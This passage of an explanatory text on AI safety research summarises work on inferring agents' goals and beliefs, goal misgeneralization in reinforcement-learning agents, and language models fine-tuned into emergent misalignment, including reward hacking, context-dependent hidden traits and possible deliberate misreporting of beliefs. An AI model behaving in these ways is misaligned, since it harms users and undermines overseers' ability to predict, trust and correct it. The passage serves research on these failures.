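| Learn the planner from tasks with known rewards | 89.5% |
| Start with an optimal planner, then adjust planner and rewards together | 86.4% |
| Learn planner and rewards together with no such start | 2.6% |

The method in the last row was almost useless for inferring the agents' rewards, but it predicted their actions well. When the researchers moved the walls, it predicted 72.4% of an optimal agent's actions, compared with 63.6% for the version that started with an optimal planner. An observer who judged the methods by their predictions would have chosen the one that inferred the rewards worst.

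Learning the planner also introduced error, because the neural network was only an approximate planner. For the optimal agent, an exact planning algorithm recovered rewards worth 98.1% of the maximum, compared with 86.9% for the network trained on known rewards. For a Boltzmann-rational agent, whose mistakes the exact algorithm did not allow for, the exact algorithm achieved 8.7% and the network 91.4%.

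## How far past behaviour limits what an agent may do in a new setting

Knowing exactly what an agent wants may not be enough to predict its choices, because they also depend on what the agent believes. *Math for AI safety* (Levine, 2026) gives the example of a pizza-delivery drone whose map wrongly marks a highway as the customer's address. The drone will set the pizza down in traffic even if its goal is friendly.

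A difference in beliefs can also look like a difference in goals. Suppose one toy robot wants round things, while another wants points and believes that collecting round things earns them. They behave alike in training, and both will fetch the green balls afterwards.

In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) assume that an agent's reward function, which they call utility, is known. They work out what behaviour still leaves open about the agent's beliefs, and so about its choices in a new setting.

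### Beliefs as a causal model

They represent beliefs with a structural causal model, which consists of a set of variables, a rule for computing each variable from other variables and hidden factors, and the probabilities of the hidden factors. To represent an intervention, such as a drug that holds blood pressure at a certain level, we replace the rule for blood pressure with a constant and leave the other rules unchanged.

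Bellot and colleagues assume that an AI takes the decision with the highest expected utility according to some model of this kind. Like an as-if goal, the model only has to fit the AI's behaviour, and they do not claim that the AI stores such a model.

An AI is grounded in an environment if its model gives the right probabilities for what follows each possible decision there. A grounded medical AI correctly predicts how often patients recover on each treatment, and how often those who recover have high blood pressure. It may still be wrong about what would happen if someone changed a patient's blood pressure.

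The preference gap between two decisions, d and d\*, is the difference in expected utility that the AI believes they would have in the new setting:

Δ = E[Y | new setting, d] − E[Y | new setting, d\*].

Utility Y lies between 0 and 1, so the gap lies between −1 and 1. The observer cannot calculate it exactly, but can find its minimum across all the causal models that fit the data. If that minimum is above zero, the AI will not choose d\*.

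An AI is weakly predictable if the observer can rule out at least one decision in this way, and strongly predictable if the observer can rule out all but one. Weak predictability may be enough for safety if the decision ruled out is the dangerous one. When there are only two possible decisions, weak and strong predictability are the same.

### Two treatments and a second drug

In the paper's main example, an AI chooses between two treatments, here called A and B. Patients belong to five equally common types, but neither the AI nor the observer can see a patient's type. The type stands for factors, such as fitness and attitudes to health, that affect both blood pressure and recovery.

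| Patient type | Blood pressure at level 1? | Recovers on A? | Recovers on B? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | No |
| 2 | No | Yes | No |
| 3 | No | No | Yes |
| 4 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 5 | No | No | No |

Treatment A cures 60% of patients and treatment B cures 40%, so an AI that maximises recoveries prescribes A. Now suppose a hospital wants to use the AI for patients who all take a second drug, which fixes their blood pressure at level 1.

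Nothing changes for types 1 and 4, who were at that level already. But the data contain no outcomes for types 2, 3 and 5 at level 1, so a grounded AI could believe anything about them. It could believe that A cures none of these three types or all of them, which puts A's total between 2/5 and 5/5. The total for B lies between 1/5 and 4/5. The guaranteed minimum gaps are therefore

A over B: 0.4 − 0.8 = −0.4

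B over A: 0.2 − 1.0 = −0.8.

Both are negative, so the observer cannot rule out either treatment. Bellot and colleagues give two causal models that reproduce the table exactly. In one, A would cure 80% of patients on the second drug and B 20%. In the other, A would cure 40% and B 80%.

The hidden factors cause the difficulty. If the AI assumed that nothing hidden affects both blood pressure and recovery, it could treat the patients already at level 1 as typical of everyone. A cures all of those patients and B cures half, so the gap would be exactly 0.5 and the AI would certainly choose A. The paper shows that a milder assumption of this kind also tightens the bounds, as long as the AI makes it too.

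### The general condition

Theorem 1 extends this arithmetic to cases where the AI sees some context c before deciding, such as the patient's age. Let z be the value that the intervention sets. For each decision d, the observer needs three numbers from the training data:

- s, the share of cases with both context c and value z
- m, the average utility in those cases
- u, the share of cases in which the variable had some value other than z.

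The lowest and highest expected utilities that a grounded AI could assign to the decision are then

low(d) = m × s / (s + u)

high(d) = (m × s + u) / (s + u).

The lower limit supposes that all the unseen cases end up in context c and turn out as badly as possible, while the upper limit supposes that they turn out as well as possible. The AI is weakly predictable in context c if and only if there are two decisions for which

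low(d) − high(d\*) > 0.

In the medical example there is no context, so s is 0.4 and u is 0.6. For A, m is 1 and the lower limit is 0.4. For B, m is 0.5 and the upper limit is 0.2 + 0.6 = 0.8.

This condition is hard to meet. With the same recovery rates at level 1, the observer could rule out B only if more than two thirds of the training patients were at that level. Even if A always worked at level 1 and B never did, more than half of the patients would have to be at that level.

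The condition almost never holds for combinations that hardly occur in training. In the toy robot example, suppose colour is the context and an intervention makes every object a cube. As the share of red cubes in training shrinks towards zero, the lower limit for each action when the object is red approaches 0 and the upper limit approaches 1. The minimum gap then approaches −1, and the training data give almost no basis for predicting whether the robot will take a red cube.

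### More environments and unspecified changes

An observer can narrow the range of possible outcomes in a new setting if the AI is also grounded in environments where someone has already fixed some of the relevant variables. Suppose the new setting fixes both blood pressure and diet. Half of the original patients already have the required blood pressure and, independently, half already follow the required diet. Only a quarter meet both conditions, so the outcome in the new setting is unknown for the other 75%. In a trial that put everyone on the required diet, half would meet both, and the unknown share would fall to 50%.

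Theorem 2 covers any number of such environments. The observer calculates the limits in each one, then combines the highest lower limit for one decision with the lowest upper limit for the other. The resulting bound is never looser than the bound from the original environment alone.

Theorem 3 concerns an AI that learns that something about a variable has changed, but not how. No behaviour in the original environment then rules out any decision, and the minimum gap is always −1. For example, the medical AI could believe that every patient's blood pressure has switched to the other level. None of the outcomes in the table would apply, so either treatment could seem perfect and the other useless.

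Partial information about the change helps a little. Suppose the AI moves to an older population and learns that 90% of these patients are at level 1, compared with 40% in training. For patients at level 1, Bellot and colleagues show that the gap for A over B is at least about −0.56, but the lower bound for B over A is still only −1. They note that these bounds are not always the tightest possible.

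### When the AI pursues a proxy

So far we have assumed that the observer knows the AI's utility. If training has instead produced an AI that pursues something correlated with recovery, the observer sees recoveries but not the quantity the AI is maximising. Bellot and colleagues suppose that the AI's own measure counts at least 90% of recoveries as good outcomes.

Among patients already at level 1, those who recover on A make up 40% of all patients. The AI must count at least 90% of these outcomes as good, so the lower limit for A is 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36. The upper limit for B rises to 1, because the AI might also count failures to recover as good. The minimum gaps become

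A over B: 0.36 − 1 = −0.64

B over A: 0.18 − 1 = −0.82.

With no assumed link between recovery and the AI's measure, both gaps are −1 and the data say nothing.

Raising the 90% to 100% would not fully restore the original bounds. The gap for A over B would be −0.6 rather than −0.4, because the assumption covers only good outcomes, and the AI might like it that type 1 patients do not recover on B.

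This extension comes closest to the problem of learned goals, but its weak point is the figure of 90% agreement. The observer cannot measure the agreement because the AI's own measure is hidden. Bellot and colleagues argue that some link is likely if pursuing the proxy served the AI well in training, but this does not establish how strong the link is.

### Does the AI act on its beliefs?

All these bounds assume the AI picks the best decision according to its own model. To allow for an AI that doesn't always do so, Bellot and colleagues require the minimum gap to exceed some margin λ instead of zero. With a margin of 0.1, an observer could rule out a treatment only if the AI must believe the alternative's cure rate is more than 10 percentage points higher.

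Some language models may need a large margin. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied gpt-oss-20b, a small open-weight model, as it fetched a key, opened a door and reached a goal on a grid. They estimated its beliefs from its internal activity and its values from its choices, then used those estimates to calculate how much value each move lost compared with the best move. The average loss was 0.467 when the model had to move at once and 0.268 after it reasoned.

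Some of this loss may come from poor estimates, since the inferred values predicted only 29% of new moves before reasoning and 45% after it, with four possible moves each time. But the researchers describe three cases in which the model correctly reported that a wall blocked its way and walked into it anyway.

An observer might try to avoid the bounds by asking the AI what it believes. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested this with medical cases in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*. They asked language models for the probability that a patient had a condition and, in a separate conversation, for a diagnosis, which the model could decline to give. If the stated probability included everything relevant the model knew, the diagnosis would not help predict whether the patient had the condition beyond what the probability already showed.

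Adding the diagnosis reduced the average prediction error in all 16 combinations of model and data set. The reduction was only about 5% or 6% for GPT-5 and DeepSeek R1, compared with 15% for Llama 4 Scout. The stronger models' answers were therefore fairly good guides to their decisions. However, Yamin and colleagues note that their tests could not rule out deliberate misreporting by a sophisticated model.

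### Is the AI grounded?

Small errors in the AI's model loosen the bounds. Bellot and colleagues allowed the AI's probabilities for each treatment to differ from the true ones by a total variation distance of up to 0.1, so up to a tenth of the probability could be in the wrong place. They sampled such distributions at random and found minimum gaps of −0.55 and −0.88. Misplacing the full tenth in the worst way lowers the minimums to −0.6 and −0.9.

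Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) give some theoretical support for grounding in capable agents. In *General agents contain world models*, they prove that if an agent is good at a wide range of goals with many stages, its policy alone determines approximately where each action leads. For example, if the agent is at least 90% as likely to succeed as the best possible agent on every goal of up to 101 stages, an observer can use its policy to estimate the probability of a 50–50 outcome to within about 7.5 percentage points.

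The method is to offer the agent carefully chosen alternatives. *World Models in Pieces* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a version in which the agent can succeed by making an event happen either exactly r times in n tries or exactly r + 1 times. As r rises, a good agent stops preferring the higher number. With 99 tries and a 70% chance of the event on each try, it switches when r is about 70, so the switching point reveals the probability.

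Other researchers have since relaxed the conditions. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that act partly at random or observe only part of their environment. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026) requires good performance only on average, rather than on every goal. But beliefs about counterfactuals, such as whether a patient who died would have lived on the other treatment, still cannot be determined without further assumptions.

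These results don't justify assuming that every trained system is grounded. Richens and colleagues also prove that nothing useful about the environment can be recovered from an agent that is competent only at goals for the next step. The medical AI, which makes a single decision and then sees the outcome, looks much like such an agent.

Levine describes a 2024 theorem by Richens and Everitt that does cover single decisions. The theorem applies only to agents that choose well under many different interventions, and an observer who had watched an agent do so would have much less left to predict.

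Real agents are also competent in only some parts of their environment, so Lu and colleagues certify an agent's knowledge one transition at a time. They prove that, outside the certified transitions, any model built from the agent's behaviour must differ substantially from reality.

Watching an agent succeed does not fill these gaps. *Dual-Frontier* (2026) proves that recorded episodes, however many there are, can't always show how much of an agent's shortfall comes from a faulty model of the world. The model may be exactly right about everything the agent did and wrong only about actions it never tried, and grounding requires correct beliefs about those actions too.

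### Worst cases and likely cases

The minimum gap can be −0.4 even when the AI is unlikely to choose B. The medical example has six unknown outcomes, one for each treatment in each of the three unseen types. If these were independent coin flips, there would be 64 equally likely patterns. The AI would choose A in 42 of them and B in seven, and the treatments would tie in the other 15. Only one pattern gives the worst case of −0.4.

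But the data give no reason to assume that the coin flips are fair. Bellot and Dhir (2026), in *Foundation Models for Partial Causal Identification*, show more generally how such assumptions affect the result. They start with a probability distribution over causal models that rules none of them out, then train a neural network to estimate how likely each effect size is, given the data. With unlimited data, any such starting distribution gives the same range of possible effects, but the likelihoods within that range still depend on which distribution they choose.

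The method was tested on simple systems with two yes-or-no variables, not on an AI's beliefs. To apply it to an AI's beliefs, a researcher would need a prior distribution over causal models that reflects which ones training tends to produce.

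## Experiments on which goals reinforcement-learning agents acquire

Training may never produce a policy with an unintended goal, even if such a policy would fit the training reward. To find out which goals agents do acquire, researchers train them in video games and mazes, then move or replace objects and record what the agents pursue.

### CoinRun

Langosco and colleagues released the first demonstrations of this kind in 2021. The best-known one uses the video game CoinRun, in which an agent has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The coin is worth 10 points, and nothing else earns points. The researchers trained agents for 200 million steps on 100,000 computer-generated levels, all with the coin at the right-hand end. When they put the coin in random places, the agents still got past the enemies and obstacles but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

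The training levels varied enough to teach the agents to cope with unfamiliar obstacles, but this variety could not distinguish the goal "get the coin" from "go right". Moving the coin separates the two goals, and when the researchers placed it randomly in just 2% of the training levels, the agents became much more likely to pursue it in the test. The effect was greater when they placed it randomly in a larger share of the levels.

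An agent that runs to the right will hit some coins by accident, so the researchers also calculated how often it would miss the coin if the coin were invisible. Even agents trained only with coins at the end of a level missed the moved coin less often than this baseline, so the coin had some effect on their behavior.

Langosco and colleagues found similar behaviour in other games. A mouse that had always found cheese in the top right corner of a maze still went to that corner when the cheese was elsewhere. Another agent earned points only for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. It trained in mazes with twice as many chests as keys. When placed in mazes with twice as many keys as chests, it went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest.

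The researchers report that the behaviour in each experiment was consistent across several random seeds. This is evidence that training reliably favoured one unintended goal in these games, with no sign that different seeds led to different goals.

### A thousand maze agents

Other researchers got a different result when they repeated one of the 2021 experiments on a larger scale. The maze agent that Langosco and colleagues had trained on yellow lines chose a yellow gem over a red line in 89% of 102 trials, which suggested that it had learned to seek a colour rather than a shape.

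Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, found a flaw in this test. The software shrinks each image from 512 by 512 pixels to 64 by 64 before passing it to the agent. The shrinking erased the line about half the time but the gem only about 20% of the time, so in many trials the agent may have gone to the gem because it was the only object in the image.

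The researchers built a smaller maze in which both objects always stayed visible. Training an agent took 40 minutes on a graphics processor instead of 40 hours, so they could train more than 1,000 agents. Within each batch, the agents differed only in their random seed, which set the starting weights and the training levels. The researchers tested every agent on 1,000 new levels. They counted an 80% preference for one object as complete, because an agent heading for one object will step on the other by chance about 20% of the time.

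The first 100 agents learned to reach a yellow line. Given a choice between a red line and a yellow gem, most of them strongly preferred the gem, although several competent agents had no preference. When the researchers replaced the red line with a green one, many agents preferred the line, but others still preferred the gem.

The likely explanation lies in how the agents receive colour. An image reaches them as three separate grids of numbers, for red, green and blue, and yellow is a combination of red and green. An agent can therefore learn to find a yellow line through the red grid, the green grid or both, and nothing in training favours one over another. An agent that relies on the red grid can't detect a green line, so it goes to the gem. (The gem shows up in the green grid as well as the line does, so the choice of grid does not by itself explain why other agents preferred the line.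 They may have learned something about shape too.)

Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 100 more agents to reach a yellow line on a black background, then offered them a red line and a green line, which differed only in colour. Many agents had no clear preference, and the rest split roughly evenly between the two. The agents that preferred red had become somewhat less capable, unlike those that preferred green. How strongly an agent preferred green to red accounted for 56% of the variation in its choices between the yellow gem and the red line, so much of the apparent preference for colour over shape came from the choice of grid.

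Researchers trained 100 agents to reach a red line on a black background, so only the red channel of the image carried any information about the line. They expected the agents to behave alike, but when the agents could choose between a yellow line and a red gem, roughly half pursued each, and this split remains unexplained.

The researchers also trained 512 agents to reach a white line, which appears in all three grids, and looked for unusual behavior. One highly capable agent strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line, and none of the other 511 did. Searching through 22 measurements of each agent was bound to turn up something unusual, but they tested each pair of objects on 1,000 levels, so a strong preference is unlikely to be measurement noise.

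These agents had different as-if goals, since they competently went to different objects. The experiments do not show whether any of them had an internal objective, because a habit of moving towards whatever is bright in the red grid would produce the same choices.

### Goals and training history

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, varied the goals their agents learned rather than varying the random seed. The agents moved around 8-by-8 mazes, and each maze contained a goal object with a fixed colour and shape. An agent earned 1 point for reaching the object and lost 0.1 points for each step that did not reach it.

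Three colours and four shapes gave 12 possible goals, and the researchers trained one agent on each. They then made eight copies of every agent and trained each copy on a second goal, one for each of the eight red and black objects. That gave 12 + 12 × 8 = 108 agents. For a later analysis, they added agents whose training mazes also contained a distractor, an object that gave no reward, which brought the total to 298.

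For the tests, the researchers added a new colour and two new shapes, making 24 objects and 276 possible pairs. Each agent faced each pair in 100 mazes, and they recorded which object it reached first, if any.

These choices mostly followed a pattern, though nothing in training required them to. Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent, using the Elo system that ranks chess players. Like the model of noisy comparisons between clips of behaviour, this system makes the odds of choosing one object over another depend only on the difference between their scores, so odds multiply. If an agent chooses a cross over a ring with odds of 3 to 1, and the ring over a plus sign with odds of 2 to 1, it should choose the cross over the plus sign with odds of 6 to 1, or 86% of the time. The researchers fitted the scores to three quarters of the pairs and used them to predict which object the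 agent would choose more often in each remaining pair. The predictions were right for 89.73% of pairs, excluding those in which the agent chose the two objects at rates less than 10 percentage points apart.

These agents choose so consistently that it is reasonable to describe them as if they had goals. But an agent that approached whatever most resembled the training object would also make choices that fit a single ranking.

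Shape generally influenced the agents more than colour, the opposite of what Langosco and colleagues found. The strength of this effect depended on the shape. An agent trained on a red cross strongly preferred crosses to red objects, while an agent trained on a red diamond strongly preferred red objects and had only a weak preference for diamonds. Black had the least influence of any colour, perhaps because the maze walls were also black.

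Goals from the first stage of training also persisted. An agent trained on a blue diamond and then on a red cross still strongly preferred blue things and diamonds, although neither feature brought any reward in the second stage. When the two goals shared a feature, the agent valued the shared feature more and the new feature less. For example, an agent trained on a red diamond and then on a red cross valued crosses much less than an agent trained only on the red cross. Reversing the order of two such goals could therefore change an agent's final preferences considerably.

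### Latent policy gradients

Brown and Young also tried to predict an agent's preferences from its training history alone. Their method, latent policy gradients, replaces the agent's 4.8 million weights with ten hidden numbers and simulates how training would change those numbers.

An object is described by a list φ of ten entries, one for each colour and shape, with a 1 for each feature it has and a 0 for the rest. Its value to the agent is

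v = φ · Sw,

where S is a table of numbers, the same for all agents, that controls how quickly each feature gains value and how much training on one feature affects another. If the object is alone in a maze, the model gives the probability that the agent reaches it as P = e^v / (1 + e^v).

Simulated training adjusts w in small steps to increase

P + τh(P),

where h(P) = −P log P − (1 − P) log(1 − P) is largest when P is one half. The second term keeps the simulated agent from becoming perfectly reliable. The slope of the whole expression with respect to P is 1 − τv, so training stops when v = 1/τ. The researchers' best fit was τ = 0.698, which gives a final value of 1.43 and a probability of about 81%. If there is a second stage of training, it starts from the w that the first stage produced.

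An outer loop repeats the simulation for all 298 agents and adjusts S, τ and the starting value of w until the predictions fit the agents' real choices as well as possible. Together, these contain 57 adjustable numbers, which all the agents share.

When training raises the value of its goal φ by one point, the value of another object φ′ changes by

(φ′ · SSᵀφ) / (φ · SSᵀφ).

This ratio measures how similar the two objects are for learning. With the fitted numbers, each point a red cross gains adds about 0.63 points to a blue cross and 0.25 to a red ring, so an agent trained on the red cross will favour other crosses over other red things.

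The same arithmetic explains why learning one goal can limit how much an agent learns of a later one. Training on a red diamond also raises the value of a red cross, because both are red. If the first stage runs to completion, the red cross's value needs to rise about half as much as it would in an untrained agent, so the second stage adds correspondingly less value to crosses.

The table gives the average error of several ways of predicting the agents' choices, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between predicted and observed frequencies.

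| Method | Average error |
|---|---|
| Equal probability for each object and for reaching neither | 0.368 |
| Latent policy gradients, using only the last stage of training | 0.204 |
| Latent policy gradients, ignoring the order of the stages | 0.153 |
| Latent policy gradients, full version | 0.151 |
| Separate scores fitted to each agent's own choices | 0.092 |

The order of training made little difference to the overall error, although it strongly affected some agents. The full version did nearly as well on training histories the researchers had held back, with an error of 0.153. When they fitted it only to agents with one stage of training, its error on agents with two stages was 0.185, about half the error from guessing.

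The method identified the agent's more frequent choice of object in 87.71% of cases, or 79.03% excluding episodes in which the agent reached neither object. The lower figure is fairer to compare with the 89.73% for Elo scores, which also predict a choice between two objects. The Elo scores had the advantage of being fitted to each agent's own behaviour.

Brown and Young trained each agent with only one seed. They suggest that the many similar training histories serve much the same purpose as repeated seeds. These help to average out chance when comparing, say, crosses with diamonds, but they can't show whether retraining an agent on a red cross with a new seed would produce the same preferences. Some indirect evidence suggests that it often would. The method predicts an agent's choices from its training history without using its seed, and it could not predict them so well if the seed determined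 most of them. It still makes some errors, so the seed may determine the choice between particular pairs, as it did with the red and green lines.

### Rare levels that separate two goals

In CoinRun, moving the coin in 2% of levels made a large difference. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, studied what happens when such levels are even rarer. They call a level distinguishing if a policy that is optimal for some proxy goal can fall short of the best possible return on the true goal by more than an amount C. In all other levels they consider, every policy that is optimal for the proxy is also optimal for the true goal.

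Suppose returns run from 0 to 1, and a share α of the training levels are distinguishing. A policy that always pursues the proxy loses nothing in the other levels and at most 1 in each distinguishing level, so its average loss is at most α. Real training rarely finds the exact optimum. If it guarantees only a policy within ε of the best, and α ≤ ε, then it could produce the proxy policy. The robot that fetches only balls is near-optimal for the same reason when cubes are rare.

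If a share β of the levels the agent meets after training are distinguishing, some such policy loses more than βC on average. With α and ε both at 1%, β at 100% and C at 0.9, a policy that looked 99% perfect in training could lose more than 90% of the available return afterwards. The theorem shows only that such a policy exists, and Abdel Sadek and colleagues state that they do not model which policies training favours.

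Their remedy is to train on regret, which for a policy π in a level θ is

regret = best possible return in θ − return of π in θ.

In minimax regret training, an adversary picks the mix of levels that gives the current policy the most regret, and training adjusts the policy to minimize that worst case. A mouse that always goes to the corner has no regret when the cheese is there and a lot when it is elsewhere. The adversary therefore fills the training set with levels where the cheese is elsewhere, even if they were rare at first.

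The proof that this works starts with a policy that can tell which level it is in. Such a policy could act optimally in every level, so the smallest possible worst-case regret is zero. Any policy within ε of that minimum has a regret of at most ε in every level, and therefore in any later mix of levels.

The guarantee requires an adversary that can produce the levels that will matter and a reward function that is correct in them. If the policy can't distinguish between levels, some regret may be unavoidable and the guarantee weakens. When the researchers had the adversary minimise the policy's return instead of maximising regret, it mostly produced mazes in which walls cut the mouse off from the cheese, so the agents learned almost nothing.

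### Results in three grid worlds

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested these ideas on three tasks based on those of Langosco and colleagues, varying the share of distinguishing levels from 0 to 100%. Standard training samples levels at random. The table shows roughly how large the share had to be before this training produced agents that pursued the true goal.

| Task | True goal | Proxy goal | Share needed |
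|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | Reach the cheese | Reach the corner | 10% |
| Cheese on a dish | Reach the cheese | Reach the dish | 1% |
| Keys and chests | Open chests | Collect keys | 10% |

Below these shares, the agents still did well in ordinary levels and pursued the proxy in distinguishing ones.

Training on regret usually needed far fewer distinguishing levels. In the task with the cheese in the corner, every version worked when 1% of levels were distinguishing. The strongest version stores the levels with the most regret, makes edited copies of them and uses a separate program to calculate the best possible return. It was robust in all three tasks even when only one level in 100,000 was distinguishing.

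In practice, such a program is usually unavailable, so researchers have to estimate the best possible return from the agent's own past scores. With that estimate, the same method did worse than standard training on keys and chests. The agent rarely did well by chance where chests were scarce, so the method underestimated its regret there. When there were no distinguishing levels to start with, regret-based training succeeded only if the edits could create them, for example by moving the cheese.

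Extending standard training helped less than most regret-based versions did. In the dish task, when 0.1% of levels were distinguishing levels, standard training gradually stopped producing the proxy goal as it continued past 200 million steps. When distinguishing levels were rarer, even 1.5 billion steps of standard training did not match what most regret-based versions achieved in 200 million.

The dish task also shows how much the agent's input matters. The researchers had deliberately favoured the proxy by marking the dish's position in six grids and the cheese's in only one. With one grid for each, standard training was fairly robust even when distinguishing levels were rare. The proxy policy fitted the training reward equally well in both versions, but training was much more likely to produce it in the six-grid version.

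Some trained agents had no simple goal. When the researchers moved the cheese around a fixed maze, some policies reached it in many positions but failed to in others, so neither "reach the cheese" nor "reach the corner" describes them accurately.

### How typical are unintended goals?

These studies leave little doubt that a policy with an unintended goal can fit the training reward. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove this for cases where levels that distinguish the intended goal from the unintended one are rare, and the CoinRun agents are examples of such policies.

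Researchers have also measured how readily training produces policies with unintended goals, but only in tasks designed to bring the problem out. They chose proxies that looked easy to learn, and in one case made the proxy even easier. A threshold of 10% in a maze is therefore weak evidence of how often training goes wrong in general. The experiments also do not measure what share of all near-optimal policies have unintended goals, because a training procedure does not sample those policies evenly.

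The best evidence that different seeds can lead to different goals comes from Ramanauskas and Şimşek, who report each agent's preferences in a simplified maze. Abdel Sadek and colleagues used several seeds but mainly report averages. An average score halfway between success and failure could mean that half the agents learned the true goal, or that all of them pursued it half the time.

Agents trained with different seeds do not always differ in their goals, either. Dash (2026), in *Functional Graphs for Predicting and Explaining Goal Failure in Sparse Goal-Conditioned RL*, trained 20 agents to reach any specified square on an 8-by-8 grid. Their success rates ranged from 26% to 67%, although only the seed differed. The failing agents got stuck on other squares or went in loops, so the agents differed mostly in competence, as the taxi policies did.

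Training with only a few random seeds can easily miss an uncommon goal. If one run in ten produces the goal, eight runs have a 43% chance of missing it. If one run in 512 does, the chance is more than 98%. Ramanauskas and Şimşek needed hundreds of runs to find their rarest agents, and they point out that repeatedly training a frontier model in this way would be infeasible.

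## Experiments on language models whose training fits several motives

Fine-tuning an existing language model takes far less compute than training one from scratch, so researchers can choose training answers that several motives would explain, fine-tune a model on them, and see how it behaves in other situations. For example, a model fine-tuned only on code with hidden security flaws might write such code out of a narrow habit, a broad tendency to harm the people it talks to, or a goal of giving whatever answer scores well.

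| Motive | Coding requests in training | A user writes "I am bored" | A coding request where secure code scores higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow habit | Flawed code | Ordinary reply | Flawed code |
| Broad tendency to harm | Flawed code | Harmful suggestion | Flawed code |
| Wish to score well | Flawed code | Whatever reply it expects to score best | Secure code |

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) defines training as ambiguous between two goals if both make the same policies optimal in all the training distributions.

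"Motive" here means an as-if goal, because these experiments mostly record what the models write. Two fine-tuned models belong to the same Rashomon set only if they perform about equally well on the same training data, and several of the comparisons below don't meet that condition.

### Emergent misalignment

In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a safety-trained language model to write insecure code. The model then gave misaligned answers to unrelated messages, even ones as simple as "I am bored". For example, it became more likely to promote anti-human views, according to *Inoculation Prompting* (Tan, Woodruff and colleagues, 2025). Fine-tuning on similar code without the flaws did not have this effect.

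Other researchers have produced emergent misalignment by training models on risky financial advice and on examples of reward hacking (getting a high score without doing the task as intended). Tan and colleagues even produced it with harmless statements of unpopular taste, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos, but not with statements of popular taste.

A narrow coding habit can't explain hostile answers to questions unrelated to code. The misalignment also depended on the apparent reason for the code. It was milder when the training conversations presented the insecure code as educational material, even though the model was still learning to write it.

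Another remaining explanation, besides a broad tendency to harm, is that fine-tuning can weaken earlier safety training. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on people's answers to online chemistry questions, using either the most upvoted answer to each question or the most downvoted. The downvoted answers caused more misalignment, but the upvoted ones also caused some, even though they presumably contained little malice for a model to learn.

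The misalignment is also uneven. Zhang and colleagues had other language models score the answers for harmlessness out of 100, and the average scores ranged from 73 to 99 across questions. On a set of 320 harmful requests, the fine-tuned models' scores had an average correlation of 0.3 with those of the pretrained model, which had no safety training. This suggests that fine-tuning partly brought back older behaviour, although most of the variation remains unexplained.

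### Narrow and general solutions

A model that gives risky financial advice but otherwise behaves well would also fit the financial training data. In 2026, Soligo, Turner and colleagues compared narrow solutions of this kind with the general one. According to Zhang and colleagues, Soligo's team concluded that the general solution is much easier to reach, based on measures of efficiency and stability. (Roughly, an efficient solution needs only a small change to the weights, and a stable one still fits the data after small disturbances to them.) The narrow solution may still be in the Rashomon set, depending on the tolerance, because being harder to reach does not by itself make it a worse fit.

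Zhang and colleagues looked for narrower solutions by varying the learning schedule, which controls the size of the weight updates at each stage of training. They fine-tuned a 32-billion-weight model on the risky financial advice under several schedules, then searched for pairs of runs in which one had both a lower training loss and a better alignment score than the other. The largest difference in alignment within such a pair was small and shrank as they sampled more answers, so much of it was probably noise.

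This experiment comes closest to comparing members of one Rashomon set, because all the runs used the same data and the researchers compared their losses directly. They found no sign of two equally good models with clearly different motives. But changing the schedule is a limited way to search for such models, just as refitting with different penalties was on the COMPAS data.

Zhang and colleagues also show why matching the losses matters. For most combinations of model and data, runs with lower training loss were more misaligned. If a researcher compares a well-behaved run with a badly behaved one without matching their losses, the two may differ only because the well-behaved run learned less of the training data.

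### Inoculation prompting

Tan and colleagues created a language version of the example with red and round objects. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, on school mathematics problems whose answers were all in Spanish and in capital letters. The model then used both Spanish and capitals on other topics.

The researchers repeated the training with the instruction "You always speak in Spanish" before each problem, then removed it for the tests. This model answered general questions in English, often in capitals. When the training instruction was about capitals instead, the model answered in Spanish and almost never in capitals. Adding a training instruction that asks for the unwanted behaviour is called inoculation prompting.

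The table shows the results for a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, which the researchers told to be concise during the tests.

| Instruction during training | English in capitals | Spanish without capitals |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 2% | 0% |
| Speak Spanish | 75% | 0% |
| Use capitals | 0% | 96% |

Without the request to be concise, the 75% fell to 35%, so the effect depends partly on the wording of the test.

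The instruction changes the training data, so these models do not belong to one Rashomon set. The rule "speak Spanish only when told to" fits the data with the instruction but not the original data, where the answers are in Spanish without any instruction. The rule "always speak Spanish" fits both. Inoculation therefore works by making the data more ambiguous, and the model tends to learn the rule that the original data rule out.

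The experiments on emergent misalignment are a closer match. Tan and colleagues put the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" before training examples of insecure code, reward hacking and unpopular taste. When tested without the instruction, the trained models gave very few misaligned answers to general questions but still showed the narrow behaviour they had been trained on. Models trained on insecure code with or without the instruction thus both write insecure code when asked for code, and differ mainly on other topics. We would expect this from two models in the same Rashomon set, although a judge's ratings of the code compare them less precisely than training loss would.

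The instruction has to describe the unwanted behaviour. One that mentioned subtle errors in the code prevented most of the misalignment, while a similar instruction that left out the errors did not. Tan and colleagues suggest that a good instruction makes the training answers less surprising, so training does less to change the model's general behaviour. To test this, they first taught a model that a named character speaks Spanish. Telling the model during later training that it was this character worked about as well as telling it to speak Spanish. The same method had a much weaker effect with a character who uses capitals.

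Even after inoculation, short instructions about the kind of code the model writes could bring out broadly misaligned answers, though these instructions had not appeared in training and did not ask for misalignment. Tan and colleagues suggest that an inoculated model may have learned to show the unwanted trait only in certain contexts. A developer who tested such a model only with the usual instructions would see very little of the trait.

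### Agreement, ambience and cheating

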